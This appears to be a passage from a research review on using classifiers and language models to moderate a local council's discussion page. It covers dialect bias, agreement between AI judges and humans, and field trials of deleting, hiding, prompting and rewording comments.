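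The problem persists in tools that people still use. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, an open classifier from the makers of Detoxify. On average, the classifier scored text in African American English 1.8 times as high for toxicity as text in Standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate".

The number of extra comments a site would delete depends on where the scores fall relative to its threshold, so it can't be calculated from these averages alone. With a threshold of 0.7, a comment that scored 0.1 in the standard form and 0.18 in dialect would stay up in both versions, while one that scored 0.4 and 0.72 would be deleted only in dialect. Ghimire considers the threshold more harmful than the biased score, because a rule that looks neutral then turns the bias into discrimination.

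Reclaimed slurs raise a similar problem. These are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often with affection. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran the tweets of prominent American drag queens through a widely used toxicity scorer. Many of the drag queens got higher toxicity scores than white nationalists did.

Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) organised *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, a contest in which 19 teams built systems to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian, Spanish and English posts. One version of the task supplied the writers' biographies, on the reasonable view that the meaning of a slur depends on who uses it. A council that did the same would have to collect information about residents' identities to judge whether their posts were hostile, and many residents might prefer to have a post wrongly flagged now and then.

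General language models have not clearly solved the dialect problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models and found that they were biased towards continuing a text in Standard American English even when it began in African American English. Constructions such as "ain't nobody" triggered the bias most strongly. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which developers use to steer a language model's answers during training, also tend to give the dialect lower scores. Neither finding measures how often such a model would delete a comment, but the first suggests that a model used to soften an insult might also change the dialect.

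### Scoring reasons and replies

To judge a justification, a program has to work out how the parts of a comment fit together, and to judge reciprocity it also has to know what came before. Early automatic measures relied on proxies. Oswald's *Automating the analysis of online deliberation* compared several of them with human coding of Reddit discussions about the 2020 wildfires in Australia and California. Longer comments tended to contain more argument, and toxicity scores corresponded to the coders' judgements of respect. Length can be useful for comparing thousands of comments, but it is a poor reason to question one person's comment, because a short comment can still explain an objection.

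*Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?* (Stolwijk and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 50 measures on 3,862 comments about news videos. Language models (Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) and other recent methods performed better than word lists and other simple techniques. The size of the improvement depended heavily on what was being measured, and performance varied widely among models of the same type.

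Those models are now old, and Frey and colleagues are more optimistic in their October 2026 study. They compared several open-weight models and labelled the climate comments with the one that best balanced predictive performance, size and computing requirements. They conclude that language models can reliably detect even storytelling and emotion, which earlier classifiers handled badly because the cues are subtle and the examples rare.

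Overall accuracy is misleading when a quality is rare. If three comments in 100 tell a story, a program that never detects one is still 97 percent accurate. A council choosing a model should therefore ask for precision and recall on each quality the council plans to act on. It should also expect better figures than a researcher would need to compare public speakers with other users, because some errors cancel out in a large comparison, but a needless warning still affects the person who gets it.

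### When the coders disagree

All these figures measure agreement with human coders, so they are hard to interpret when the coders disagree with each other. In the first test of the Discourse Quality Index, two coders assigned speeches the same level of justification 73.2 percent of the time. Suppose a model trained on the first coder's ratings matched them on 95 percent of speeches. It could match the second coder's on at most 78.2 percent (the 73.2 percent where the coders agree, plus the 5 percent where the model differs from the first). A developer who tested the model only against the first coder would report 95 percent accuracy, even though the second coder would disagree with it on more than a fifth of the speeches.

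A recent comparison suggests that the problem is worse for reasoning than for respect. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two people scored the same 105 turns from Korean-language debates generated by GPT-6-sol. The table shows weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. It is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

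| Quality | Two humans | Two AI judges | One human and one AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| Appeal to the common good | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Respect | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.70 |
| Reciprocity | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.27 to 0.59 |

Two researchers on the project, with only brief written guidance, agreed fairly well when rating respect but barely at all when rating justification. On a scale from 0 to 3, one gave an average of 1.36 for justification and the other 2.39, so much of the disagreement probably came from one being stricter. Turns from a single model may also be too alike to rank easily. More training for the raters and more varied comments would probably improve agreement.

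The AI judges agreed with each other more than the humans did on every quality, especially reciprocity. They could still all be wrong if they respond to the same superficial cues. GPT-6-sol gave its own debates 2.75 for justification, while the other two models gave them an average of 1.95. A moderator that drafts reasons for residents should therefore not grade those reasons.

A high score for respect and reciprocity doesn't show that participants were listening. When the researchers told the simulated participants at the start which side they were on, or had them argue for that side in an opening turn, none of them changed sides. Those debates still scored higher on both measures than debates in which 47 percent of participants changed sides. The two AI judges could detect when a turn mentioned an opponent's point, but their scores didn't show whether the point had any effect on the participant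 who mentioned it.

### Length, polish and politics

A judge can favour a longer answer even when the extra length adds nothing. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, measured a bias toward longer responses of 17.3 percent in AI judges and 12.9 percent in human ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added meaningless padding to answers and measured a resulting bias of 0.547 in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and roughly 0.13 in the much stronger MiniMax models. Even so, one MiniMax model changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A majority vote among several AI judges didn't reliably help, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

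Longer arguments may also be harder to judge. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models with plain instructions assessed short arguments more accurately than long ones. Giving the models worked examples or having them reason step by step reduced the gap.

Polished writing may sway people as much as it sways programs. Jundi, Vecchi and colleagues (2025), in *It Is Not Only the Negative that Deserves Attention!*, asked people to rate moderators' replies, some written by professionals and some by Llama 3. The AI's replies were over a third longer on average and got higher ratings on every quality. Ratings of the professionals' replies depended more on whether they dealt with a real problem in the comment, so the AI's higher ratings may reflect form. When raters chose between two replies to the same comment, they slightly preferred the professional's. A council could likewise have its program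 compare comments in pairs, in both orders, instead of grading them one at a time.

The evidence on whether AI judges favour one political side is indirect. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score answers on a political scale, with positive numbers for left and negative for right. On average, they gave a clearly left-leaning answer 50.1, a clearly right-leaning one -62.3, and a deliberately balanced one 15.5. The judges could tell the sides apart but placed the balanced answer left of centre. A model could make that mistake and still grade arguments fairly. To test for fair grading, the council would have to swap the conclusions of equally complete arguments, as the viewpoint test requires, and see whether the scores change.

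### When to step in

A facilitator must also decide whether a comment needs a response. In their July 2026 study, Tsirmpas and colleagues gave experts and six open models (two sizes each of OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3) six-comment excerpts from forums, debates and group conversations, and asked whether they would encourage something, discourage something or not intervene in each. Ten experts completed the task.

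Most experts stayed out of a large majority of the discussions, while the models readily encouraged people. In the 36 cases where no expert agreed with the majority of the models, 61 percent of the experts' judgements were to stay out, compared with 6 percent of the models'. Many of the excerpts contained little more than greetings, thanks or someone telling a long story. Most models changed little when their instructions warned against intervening too often.

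Some of the models also missed hostility that the experts saw. In an argument about gender roles and childcare, one person aimed a crude, graphic description of pregnancy at another. All ten experts and the two Llama models would have discouraged this. Three of the other models would have encouraged the participants, and the fourth would have both encouraged and discouraged them. Tsirmpas and colleagues suspect that the models responded to the exchange of arguments and overlooked how people were delivering them. If so, an AI moderator that intervenes on reasoning could encourage someone who is being abusive.

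In a second test, they had programs predict where real facilitators had stepped in. ModernBERT, a small classifier that they trained for the task, generally did better than the language models, but only 32 to 42 percent of the interventions it predicted were real. Raising its threshold barely improved that figure and quickly reduced the number of real interventions it found. The council could get fewer false alarms from the invented toxicity classifier by accepting more misses, but it would gain almost nothing by doing the same with ModernBERT.

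The experts' restraint is a reasonable but unproven benchmark, because no participant reported whether a question would have helped. The models were also small or old by late 2026 standards, and a current frontier model might be better at judging when to intervene.

### What each mistake costs

The probability threshold at which a program should act depends on how much harm its mistakes do. If a false alarm does harm F and a miss does harm M, acting makes sense when the probability that a comment deserves it exceeds F / (F + M).

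If the council considers deleting a harmless comment nine times as bad as leaving an insult up, it should delete only when the probability of an insult is above 90 percent. If it considers a needless question a quarter as bad as failing to ask for a missing reason, it should ask whenever the probability that a reason is missing is above 20 percent (0.25/1.25). The council has to decide how bad each mistake is, and the rule needs a real probability rather than a raw score. On the page where one comment in 20 is toxic, the comment that scored 0.87 had about a 26 percent chance of being toxic, far below the 90 percent needed to delete it.

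Wrongly deleting a comment should count as a worse error than asking a needless question, because a deletion is hard to notice and undo. Other residents can't see the mistake, and the writer has to appeal to get her comment back. If wrongful deletions fall mostly on speakers of one dialect or on an angry minority, they can also distort the range of views the council sees. A needless question leaves the comment up, and the writer can ignore the question unless an answer is compulsory.

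Questions can still do harm, and the harm grows with their number. At ModernBERT's level of precision, around 60 of every 100 questions would come at points where a human facilitator had kept quiet. Some would hurt more than others. For example, the cleaner who wrote about walking to work in the dark might take "Can you explain why this matters to you?" as proof that nobody had read her comment.

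The harm from a miss also depends on what the program overlooks. If it misses an unsupported claim, another resident can still ask for the reason, but a missed threat harms the person it targets immediately. Whatever threshold the council chooses, it should give that person a way to reach a human moderator.

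## Do interventions on tone make debate less hostile?

Detecting insults helps the council only if acting on them improves the page. A page can become less hostile because residents see fewer insults, write fewer, or think better of the people they disagree with, and any of these can happen without the others. Platforms have mostly measured what people see and write, while researchers who test rewording have mostly asked people how they felt afterwards.

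### Deleting and hiding comments

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, analysed 412 million public Facebook comments that adults in the US wrote between June and August 2022. A Facebook classifier scored comments from 0 to 1 for how likely they were to break the platform's rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment unless readers changed a setting to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment, leaving no sign of it for other readers, and warned the writer.

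The researchers compared people whose comments scored just above Facebook's deletion threshold with people whose comments scored just below it. Comparing everyone whose comments were deleted with everyone else would be misleading, because people who threaten violence online differ from people who don't. If the threshold is 0.90, for example, a comment scoring 0.901 is much like one scoring 0.899, and a stray word could have put either on the other side. The two groups of writers should therefore be equally hot-tempered on average. Facebook deletes only the comments above the threshold, so if the groups behave differently afterwards, deletion is the likely cause. This method, called regression discontinuity, works only if nothing else changes suddenly at the threshold and writers can't aim to land just below it.

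The threshold did not fully determine which comments were deleted, because users could report a comment that scored below it and other systems could spare one that scored above it. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the probability of deletion. For example, suppose that crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 20 to 70 percent, and that writers just above it go on to break the rules 0.06 fewer times on average. Crossing the threshold led to deletion for only half of the comments, so the effect of one deletion is 0.06 / 0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations.

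The table shows some of the results. A violation is a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted, and a short thread has 20 or fewer comments before the deletion.

| Whose later comments | Violations just below the threshold | Effect of deletion on violations | Comments just below the threshold | Effect of deletion on comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in a short thread | 1.5 | -0.95 | 27.7 | -13.2 |
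| First-time offenders, 7 days | 0.23 | -0.12 | 13 | -4.6 |
| First-time offenders, 28 days | not given | -0.19 | not given | -2.0 (not significant) |

Some of the improvement in short threads came from people commenting less. Deletion cut later comments by nearly half and violations by nearly two-thirds, so by a rough calculation the rate fell from 5.4 violations per 100 comments to 3.8. First-time offenders provide better evidence that people changed how they wrote. Four weeks later they were still breaking the rules less, although the drop in their commenting had shrunk and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, broke the rules less over four weeks too.

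Deletion also reduced violations by other people in short threads. They committed 0.88 fewer, which suggests that deleting one comment can stop a quarrel from spreading. The effect in longer threads was not significant, perhaps because fewer people see any one comment there.

These results may not apply to rudeness, because the people in this study were more like a resident who threatens a councillor than one who calls the councillors clowns. The researchers also counted only the violations that Facebook acted on, so a writer who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have stopped making them.

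Hiding a comment had no significant effect on later violations or on the number of comments, either by the writer or in the thread. Facebook generally hid comments that scored just below the deletion threshold, so the study's deletion results compare deletion with hiding rather than with doing nothing.

Newer evidence from Nextdoor, where neighbours sign up with their real names and addresses, supports the finding about hiding. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials, each with 100,000 members. In the first, which began in August 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment only after someone had reported it and the company's model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. Many members had read the comments by then, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12 percent. In the second, which began in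 November 2023, Perspective API scored posts and comments almost as soon as they appeared, and Nextdoor hid anything that scored 0.70 or more. Views of offensive posts fell by 95 percent and of offensive comments by about 70 percent.

In both trials, members with the filter kept visiting, reading and posting as before, and they wrote as much offensive content as members without it. Based on these trials, platforms have little reason to worry that filtering will drive people away, but a council probably wouldn't improve people's manners by hiding insults.

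Grüning and Katsaros argue that weak filtering can't explain the result, because the much stronger filter in the second trial made no difference either. Their argument is mostly convincing, but offensive posts were very rare even without the filter. Without it, members in the second trial saw roughly one for every 1,700 posts they viewed. Removing nearly all of so few posts may not change anybody's habits, and filtering might have a different effect on a page where one comment in ten is an insult.

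Their explanation for the contrast with Facebook is that Facebook warned writers when it deleted their comments, while writers whose comments were hidden weren't told and so couldn't respond to the sanction. This is plausible, but Facebook always combined deletion with a warning, so its data can't show which of them mattered. A trial that hid comments and told the writers would help to settle this. The council has a separate reason to tell writers when their comments are hidden, since otherwise they can't contest the decision.

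### Asking people to reconsider

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a randomised trial of a prompt that Twitter showed users before they posted. The trial ran for six weeks from 26 February 2021 and enrolled 219,052 users as they were about to send an offensive reply in English. Half of them saw their draft again, with buttons to post, edit or delete it, while the other half never saw a prompt.

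Twitter used a classifier to choose the drafts. It was based on BERT, an early language model, and trained to recognise threats, sexual harassment and attacks on individuals. Before the trial, human annotators reviewed a sample of 1,929 replies that would have triggered the prompt, and a majority judged 95 percent of them toxic. Few users therefore received a prompt for a harmless reply. A program with more false alarms might annoy users and get a worse response.

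For every 100 prompts, users posted 69 replies unchanged, cancelled 9 and revised 22. The researchers examined 100 revised replies and judged 37 milder than the original, 60 equally offensive and 3 worse. In 23 cases the writer had made no real change, and in 18 had only disguised a swear word with asterisks or something similar. Altogether, about 17 prompts in 100 led to a cancelled or milder reply.

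Over the whole trial, users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4 percent fewer than the 6.20 in the other group. The effect was small partly because Twitter showed each user at most two prompts a day. The average user in the prompted group saw about two prompts in total, far fewer than the offensive replies they sent. On average, the prompts reduced hostility without significantly changing the total number of replies.

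Some of the effect lasted beyond the prompt. In the prompted group, 4.3 percent fewer people went on to draft a second offensive reply, and 12.9 percent fewer drafted a fifth. (The paper's discussion puts this last figure at 20 percent, but its counts give 12.9.) Replies from people outside the trial were also slightly less likely to be offensive, at 2.9 percent for the prompted tweets compared with 3.1 percent for similar tweets from the other group.

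Prompts became less effective with repetition. Users cancelled 11 percent of drafts at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. Frequent offenders were about as likely as anyone else to revise or cancel at the first prompt, but they had the most opportunities to get used to prompts. Twitter counted offensive replies with the same classifier that triggered the prompts, so some of the measured improvement could come from users evading the classifier, for example by putting asterisks in swear words.

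Other messages about manners have had mixed results. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, 2024) compares seven nudges, which are small changes to what people see that leave their options open. None significantly affected how much participants engaged with harmful content, but nudges that told people what others typically do increased their engagement with fairly harmless content. That might improve the overall mix of a discussion, but it wouldn't reduce the number of insults.

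Rules may help more when people see them as they enter a discussion. In *Promoting Online Civility Through Platform Architecture*, Kim, McDonald and colleagues randomly varied whether Nextdoor announced community guidelines to members joining new discussion groups. According to Grüning and Katsaros, a single screen of guidelines reduced the number of comments that members reported.

*Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity* (2026) reports an experiment on an independent social platform that tested messages that never mention rudeness. Messages that encouraged curiosity as a norm made people's posts more curious and lowered a measure of the posts' toxicity by roughly a tenth. Toxicity was already low, so few users would have noticed the difference. Still, a council could reduce hostility slightly without telling anyone to be polite.

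### Suggesting different words

A prompt leaves writers to find better wording themselves, which most of Twitter's users didn't do. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested in October 2022 whether a language model could supply it. The researchers recruited 1,574 people in the US and paired supporters of stricter gun laws with people who thought the laws were about right or should be looser, to discuss gun regulation by text message. In randomly selected conversations, one of the two people had help from GPT-3.

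The program intervened at that person's first message of more than four words and at every other turn after that, holding the message back and offering three alternatives. One restated the partner's main point to show that the writer had understood it. Another acknowledged that it was legitimate to hold the partner's opinion, without agreeing with it. The third made the writer's own message more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit one, or send the original.

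Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives an example in which one person calls guns a stain on democracy, the other replies that guns help to protect it, and the first is about to send "You are incredibly naive". GPT-3 suggests three alternatives. The restatement begins "I understand that you value guns", and the validation begins "I appreciate that you want to protect democracy". The polite version begins "I think maybe you haven't considered this", which makes the same criticism without the insult.

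Argyle and colleagues report that participants accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, or about two thirds. Politeness made up 40 percent of the accepted suggestions, and restatement and validation 30 percent each. But when the researchers analysed tone, they counted 899 original messages that participants had replaced, exactly half of 1,798. Both earlier totals may therefore count each message twice, which wouldn't change the acceptance rate. The replacements contained more positive emotion, hedging, agreement and acknowledgement than the originals.

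Afterwards, participants rated the quality of the conversation, mainly whether they had felt heard, understood and respected. They also answered questions about democratic reciprocity, meaning willingness to let political opponents express and advocate their views. One item read "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation". This general attitude towards opponents differs from reciprocity in the sense of answering their arguments, because a person can respect gun owners' right to speak while ignoring everything they say.

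The partners, who never saw the suggestions, benefited most. If the writer had received at least one suggestion, the partner rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in comparable conversations without AI, and scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity. In conversations long enough for all four planned interventions, the gain in democratic reciprocity was about 6 points. The writers did not find their conversations any better, probably because their partners had no help making them feel understood. But the writers' democratic reciprocity rose to nearly the same level as their partners'.

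Views on gun policy shifted slightly across the conversations, but no more in those with AI help than in those without. This is reassuring for a council because the program improved how opponents regarded each other without pushing them towards a position.

When the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, the gains had disappeared. Only 44 percent of participants had been in conversations of the full planned length, so the 6-point figure also depends on the assumption that the suggestions didn't influence who stayed. The program intervened whatever the tone of a message, so many of the messages it reworded may already have been civil. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence for offering everyone help with wording than for rewording insults.

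*Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024) tested rewording on more heated material. Its 103 participants, from India and the US, wrote comments on homophobic and Islamophobic threads, and some could ask a language model to make their drafts more constructive. The rewritten comments were more positive, more constructive and less toxic, and participants accepted most of the suggestions. But some felt that the model had misrepresented them, and their edits made the text more hostile again. Letting writers edit the suggestions kept them in control of what they said, but it also undid some of the reduction in hostility.

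### Newer models and larger groups

More recent experiments have tested whether the instructions behind the suggestions matter. In *Relational AI*, a 2025 conference paper, 482 people talked with someone who shared their views or someone who didn't, and then played a game together. The game measured trust by whether people cooperated, rather than by survey answers about respect. "Personalised" suggestions, which matched the writer's own views and style, widened the gap between how people treated allies and opponents. "Relational" suggestions, which took account of whether the partner was an ally or an opponent, raised cooperation with opponents to the level of cooperation with allies.

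Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, studied groups instead of pairs. In July and August 2025, participants discussed a divisive topic in groups of three or four for four three-minute rounds, and could change groups after each round. In two sets of sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4o offered participants a new suggestion every time someone in their group posted. The researchers told it to reinforce the participant's stance in one set, even if that was divisive, and to acknowledge other people's points and look for common ground in the other. Participants in a third set had no help. In a fourth set, run in May 2026, they saw only a written instruction to be cooperative. Across all four sets, 711 people took part in 80 sessions.

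The cooperative suggestions made the conversations more positive and polite, and less toxic. They also kept people with different opinions in the same groups. The researchers measured how much people sorted themselves by opinion using the correlation between the opinions of people who shared a group, which is 1 when people talk only to those who agree with them and about 0 when they mix at random. This correlation fell by 0.135 over the four rounds with cooperative suggestions. With stance-reinforcing suggestions, it didn't differ significantly from the sessions without AI, although the opinions of different groups drifted further apart. Few participants changed their position, so the groups with cooperative suggestions became more mixed mainly because of who stayed and who moved to another group.

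The written instruction had no detectable effect on sorting. People who know how to be cooperative may still not manage it with only a few seconds to reply, whereas GPT-4o did it for them. But the researchers ran the instruction sessions nine months after the others, so the comparison is weaker than one between groups assigned at the same time.

GPT-4o also did much more than reword messages. It wrote suggestions from a person's survey answer before that person had typed anything, and it produced 37 percent of the messages in the cooperative sessions. In the two kinds of session with AI suggestions, people made no changes to 96 percent of the suggestions they used. Much of the improvement in tone therefore came from GPT-4o's own prose, although the messages people wrote themselves in the cooperative sessions were also more positive than those in sessions without AI. A council that wants to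 hear from residents would have to check how much of a pleasant discussion they had written themselves.

### What calmer debate leaves unmeasured

The researchers at Facebook, Nextdoor and Twitter counted violations, views and replies, but did not code whether the remaining comments gave reasons or answered anyone. Argyle and colleagues measured conversation quality by whether people felt understood. They state that deliberation researchers often use a different measure, which includes the rigour of arguments and evidence.

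They did check whether GPT-3 had changed the subject. A program sorted the messages into topics such as background checks and school safety, and the mix of topics was about the same before and after rewording. This check is useful for catching gross errors, but it can't detect a missing reason. If GPT-3 had turned the comment about the hospital's early shift into a courteous worry about the charge and left out the bus timetable, the topic would still have been the same.

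Restating an argument can also be mistaken for answering it. A resident who writes "I understand that you want less traffic outside the school, but please scrap the charge" does something useful by showing that she has read the supporter's comment. But she hasn't explained whether the charge would reduce the traffic, or why the cleaners' problem matters more. She would still score higher for respect on the Discourse Quality Index than someone who ignored the supporter, so a program that inserted such phrases throughout the page could raise its respect scores without anyone answering an argument.

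Hostility and disagreement can move in opposite directions. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) studied political comments on Reddit before and after the release of ChatGPT. Ideological polarisation rose after the release, but hostility and toxicity fell among both liberals and conservatives, in exchanges with allies and with opponents. Hostility also fell among comments that a classifier labelled as human-written, so polite machine-written text may not be the whole explanation. But such classifiers make mistakes, and other things changed over the same period, so this is weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused the change than a randomised trial would provide.

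More polarised views may mean that people state strong opinions more openly when they expect fewer insults, which would be good for honest disagreement. They could also mean that language models help people write more extreme comments in a calmer voice. Measures of hostility can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Depolarization Through Conversations With AI* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) comes closer to separating the effects of manner and argument. In two experiments with 1,035 people in total, chatbots argued against each participant's most polarised political view. Arguing with a chatbot made people's positions on the issue less extreme. When the chatbot also listened actively and was receptive to what they said, their feelings towards human opponents improved more than when it did not. The participants were arguing with a program, though, and residents debating a five-pound charge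 for driving to work may be less forgiving of a neighbour who supports it.

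## Do requests for reasons improve what people write?

A moderator that intervenes on reasoning can ask a writer to explain her comment, give her an objection to consider, or suggest that she admit what she doesn't know. Any of these might improve the comment she posts, but it is harder to tell whether she has thought any more about the issue, especially if an AI suggested the wording.

Before language models, designers tried to get people to think more by changing the comment box. *Nudge for Deliberativeness* (2020) examined three techniques for discussions of controversial issues: anchoring, which gives people a reference point; partitioning, which splits a task into parts; and prompts at the point of choice. On the council's page, these might be a note suggesting 60 words, separate boxes for the opinion and the reason, and a question beside the reply button. These techniques are inexpensive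 and treat everyone alike, but they can't detect when someone fills in the "reason" box without giving a reason.

*CrossWeave* (2026) describes a discussion platform where an AI "teacher" comments on a draft and suggests ways to strengthen it. The platform also shows three simulated replies from different kinds of reader and disables the submit button for several seconds to encourage the writer to read them.

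### Feedback on request

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, tested feedback on drafts in January 2025. They put 680 Americans into groups of five for three ten-minute discussions about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others each had one GPT-4o tool: a chat assistant, conversation starters, ready-made replies, or a button that gave feedback on a draft.

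The feedback covered both tone and reasoning. GPT-4o could ask a question, encourage the writer to add evidence, point out a contradiction or warn about how the comment might come across. Of the people who had the button, 74.8 percent used it at least once, and roughly half used it in any one discussion.

People made more use of the advice when the topic was serious. In the discussion of cats and dogs, they left 41.7 percent of drafts unchanged after reading the feedback. In the political discussion, the most common revision was to the argument, but only in 19 cases, or 17.3 percent. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, sorted the revisions. The researchers had defined the argument category as improvements in reasoning, logic and argument strength, so there was no separate category for arguments that changed without improving.

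Readers did not clearly prefer the resulting threads. Members of groups with the feedback button gave more dislikes than members of groups without AI. They also rated the replies they received lower, but the gap was 0.09 points on a five-point scale and not significant in a regression controlling for age, education and party. However, they judged that other members shared their values 42.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.9 percent in the groups without AI.

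These ratings pooled all three topics, so the political threads might have been rated above or below the average. Suspicion of AI use may also have affected the ratings. Participants believed that 39.1 percent of the other people in the feedback groups had used AI, against 13.8 percent in the groups without feedback. A council that offered a similar button could expect some residents to work on their arguments, but this experiment gives little reason to expect that other residents would enjoy the results more.

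### Arguing with the writer

A moderator could instead give everyone a counterargument. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) tried this on a task modelled on Community Notes, the X feature that lets users add context to misleading posts. They asked 893 Democrats and Republicans to write a short note about a political post. GPT-4 then responded to each note in one of three ways, assigned at random: it argued against the note, added arguments for it, or rephrased it neutrally. The writers then revised their notes, and 1,354 other people rated how helpful the original and revised versions were.

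The paper's main conclusion is that argumentative feedback produced the largest gains among writers who engaged with it. Raters from both parties were more likely to see improvement in notes that ended up closer to the feedback, and this relationship looked steepest for argumentative feedback. But the steepness did not differ significantly between argumentative and neutral feedback for either party's raters.

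The result changes in a supplementary analysis that includes everyone who received each kind of feedback. Argumentative feedback did worse than neutral feedback, with the odds of a better result (an improved note rather than an unchanged one, or an unchanged note rather than a worse one) about 47 percent lower according to Democratic raters and 28 percent lower according to Republican raters. Supportive feedback did not differ significantly from neutral feedback.

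Feedback can look best among the writers who use it and still do worst overall. Suppose 100 writers get a counterargument and 100 get a paraphrase of their own note.

| | Counterargument | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Writers who used the feedback | 20 | 60 |
| Of these, how many improved | 15 (75 percent) | 36 (60 percent) |
| Writers who ignored it | 80 | 40 |
| Of these, how many improved | 16 (20 percent) | 6 (15 percent) |
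| All writers who improved | 31 percent | 42 percent |

The counterargument has the higher success rate among both users and non-users, but fewer of the writers who receive it improve their notes, because so few use it. Those few may also be unusually careful people who would have improved their notes anyway. Random assignment makes the two groups of 100 alike on average, but the 20 users in one group may still differ from the 60 in the other. Comparing the whole groups therefore gives better evidence of the feedback's effect. It is also more useful to a council, which can choose what feedback residents see but not who takes it seriously.

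Mohammadi and Yasseri's measure of engagement further weakens the comparison among users. They calculated how similar the final note was to the feedback, so someone who received a paraphrase of her note and changed nothing would score high, while someone who rebutted a counterargument in her own words might score low. Raters also judged the same final text used to calculate similarity, so they may simply have liked notes that read like GPT-4's prose.

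Argumentative feedback might have failed because GPT-4's instructions required it to oppose the writer consistently, whoever was right. At least two notes had already marked each of the 40 posts as misinformed, so a writer who correctly called one misleading would have received a defence of the post. Asking "What would someone who disagrees say?" would at least not have required GPT-4 to defend a bad argument. No group revised without feedback, so the experiment also can't show whether any of the three kinds of feedback was better than a second look.

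### Nudging writers towards humility

D'Alonzo and colleagues asked writers to show intellectual humility, the recognition of their own limits. To measure it, they took a codebook made for religious discussions and adapted it to political posts on Reddit. Two of three coders checked each post for four signs of humility and three of arrogance. The table gives their agreement as kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

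| Label | What it covers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humble: acknowledges personal beliefs | States a view openly or in the first person, without contempt | 0.87 |
| Humble: engages respectfully | Answers a different view and grants that it has some validity | 0.38 |
| Humble: recognises limits | Admits that one's knowledge or sources may be incomplete or biased | 1.00 |
| Humble: seeks information | Asks a genuine question or looks for new perspectives | 0.91 |
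| Arrogant: polarising language | Presents opponents as evil, less human or an existential threat | 0.67 |
| Arrogant: condescension | Belittles other people's views or intelligence | 0.36 |
| Arrogant: closed-minded absolutism | States convictions in definitive terms without engaging with other views | 0.22 |

Agreement between coders averaged 0.63, which the researchers call moderate. Coders agreed well about visible features such as a question or the word "I", but poorly about whether someone was engaging with an opponent. They agreed perfectly about recognising limits, but there were only eight examples of it. After measuring agreement, the coders reviewed every post again and settled on shared labels. A post counted as humble if it had more humble labels than arrogant ones, arrogant if it had more arrogant ones, and neutral if it had neither.

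The researchers then had GPT-4.1 sort posts into the three categories. It labelled about 40 percent of the humble posts and about 40 percent of the arrogant posts as neutral, but it rarely confused humility with arrogance. If 100 residents wrote humble comments on the council's page, the program might prompt about 40 of them to be humbler.

For the randomised trial, published in 2026, the researchers built a mock version of Reddit. Participants discussed abortion, climate change or immigration, starting from posts that opposed their views. AI characters answered their comments, and participants knew these were bots. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive nudges or not, and to meet humble, neutral or arrogant characters, which made six groups.

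In the groups with nudges, GPT-4.1 checked each draft for humility. Humble drafts appeared immediately. The program held back neutral and arrogant ones, explained what the writer could improve, and offered a rewritten version. Writers could post the rewrite, edit it first, or post their original. This nudge was closer to rewording than to a Socratic prompt.

The analysis covered 355 people, 175 with nudges and 180 without. GPT-4.1 scored each post -1 (arrogant), 0 (neutral) or 1 (humble), and the researchers averaged each person's scores. The table compares nudges with no nudges, and humble or arrogant characters with neutral ones.

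| | Humility of posts | Change in self-reported humility (10-point scale) | Number of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudges | +0.25 | 0.00 | -0.13 (not significant) |
| Humble characters | +0.10 | +0.08 (not significant) | +0.71 (not significant) |
| Arrogant characters | -0.12 | -0.23 | +0.35 (not significant) |

An effect of 0.25 is equivalent to one post in four moving up a step, from arrogant to neutral or from neutral to humble. That is about twice the effect of changing the characters around people. The nudge appeared to work better among humble or arrogant characters than among neutral ones, but the differences were not significant.

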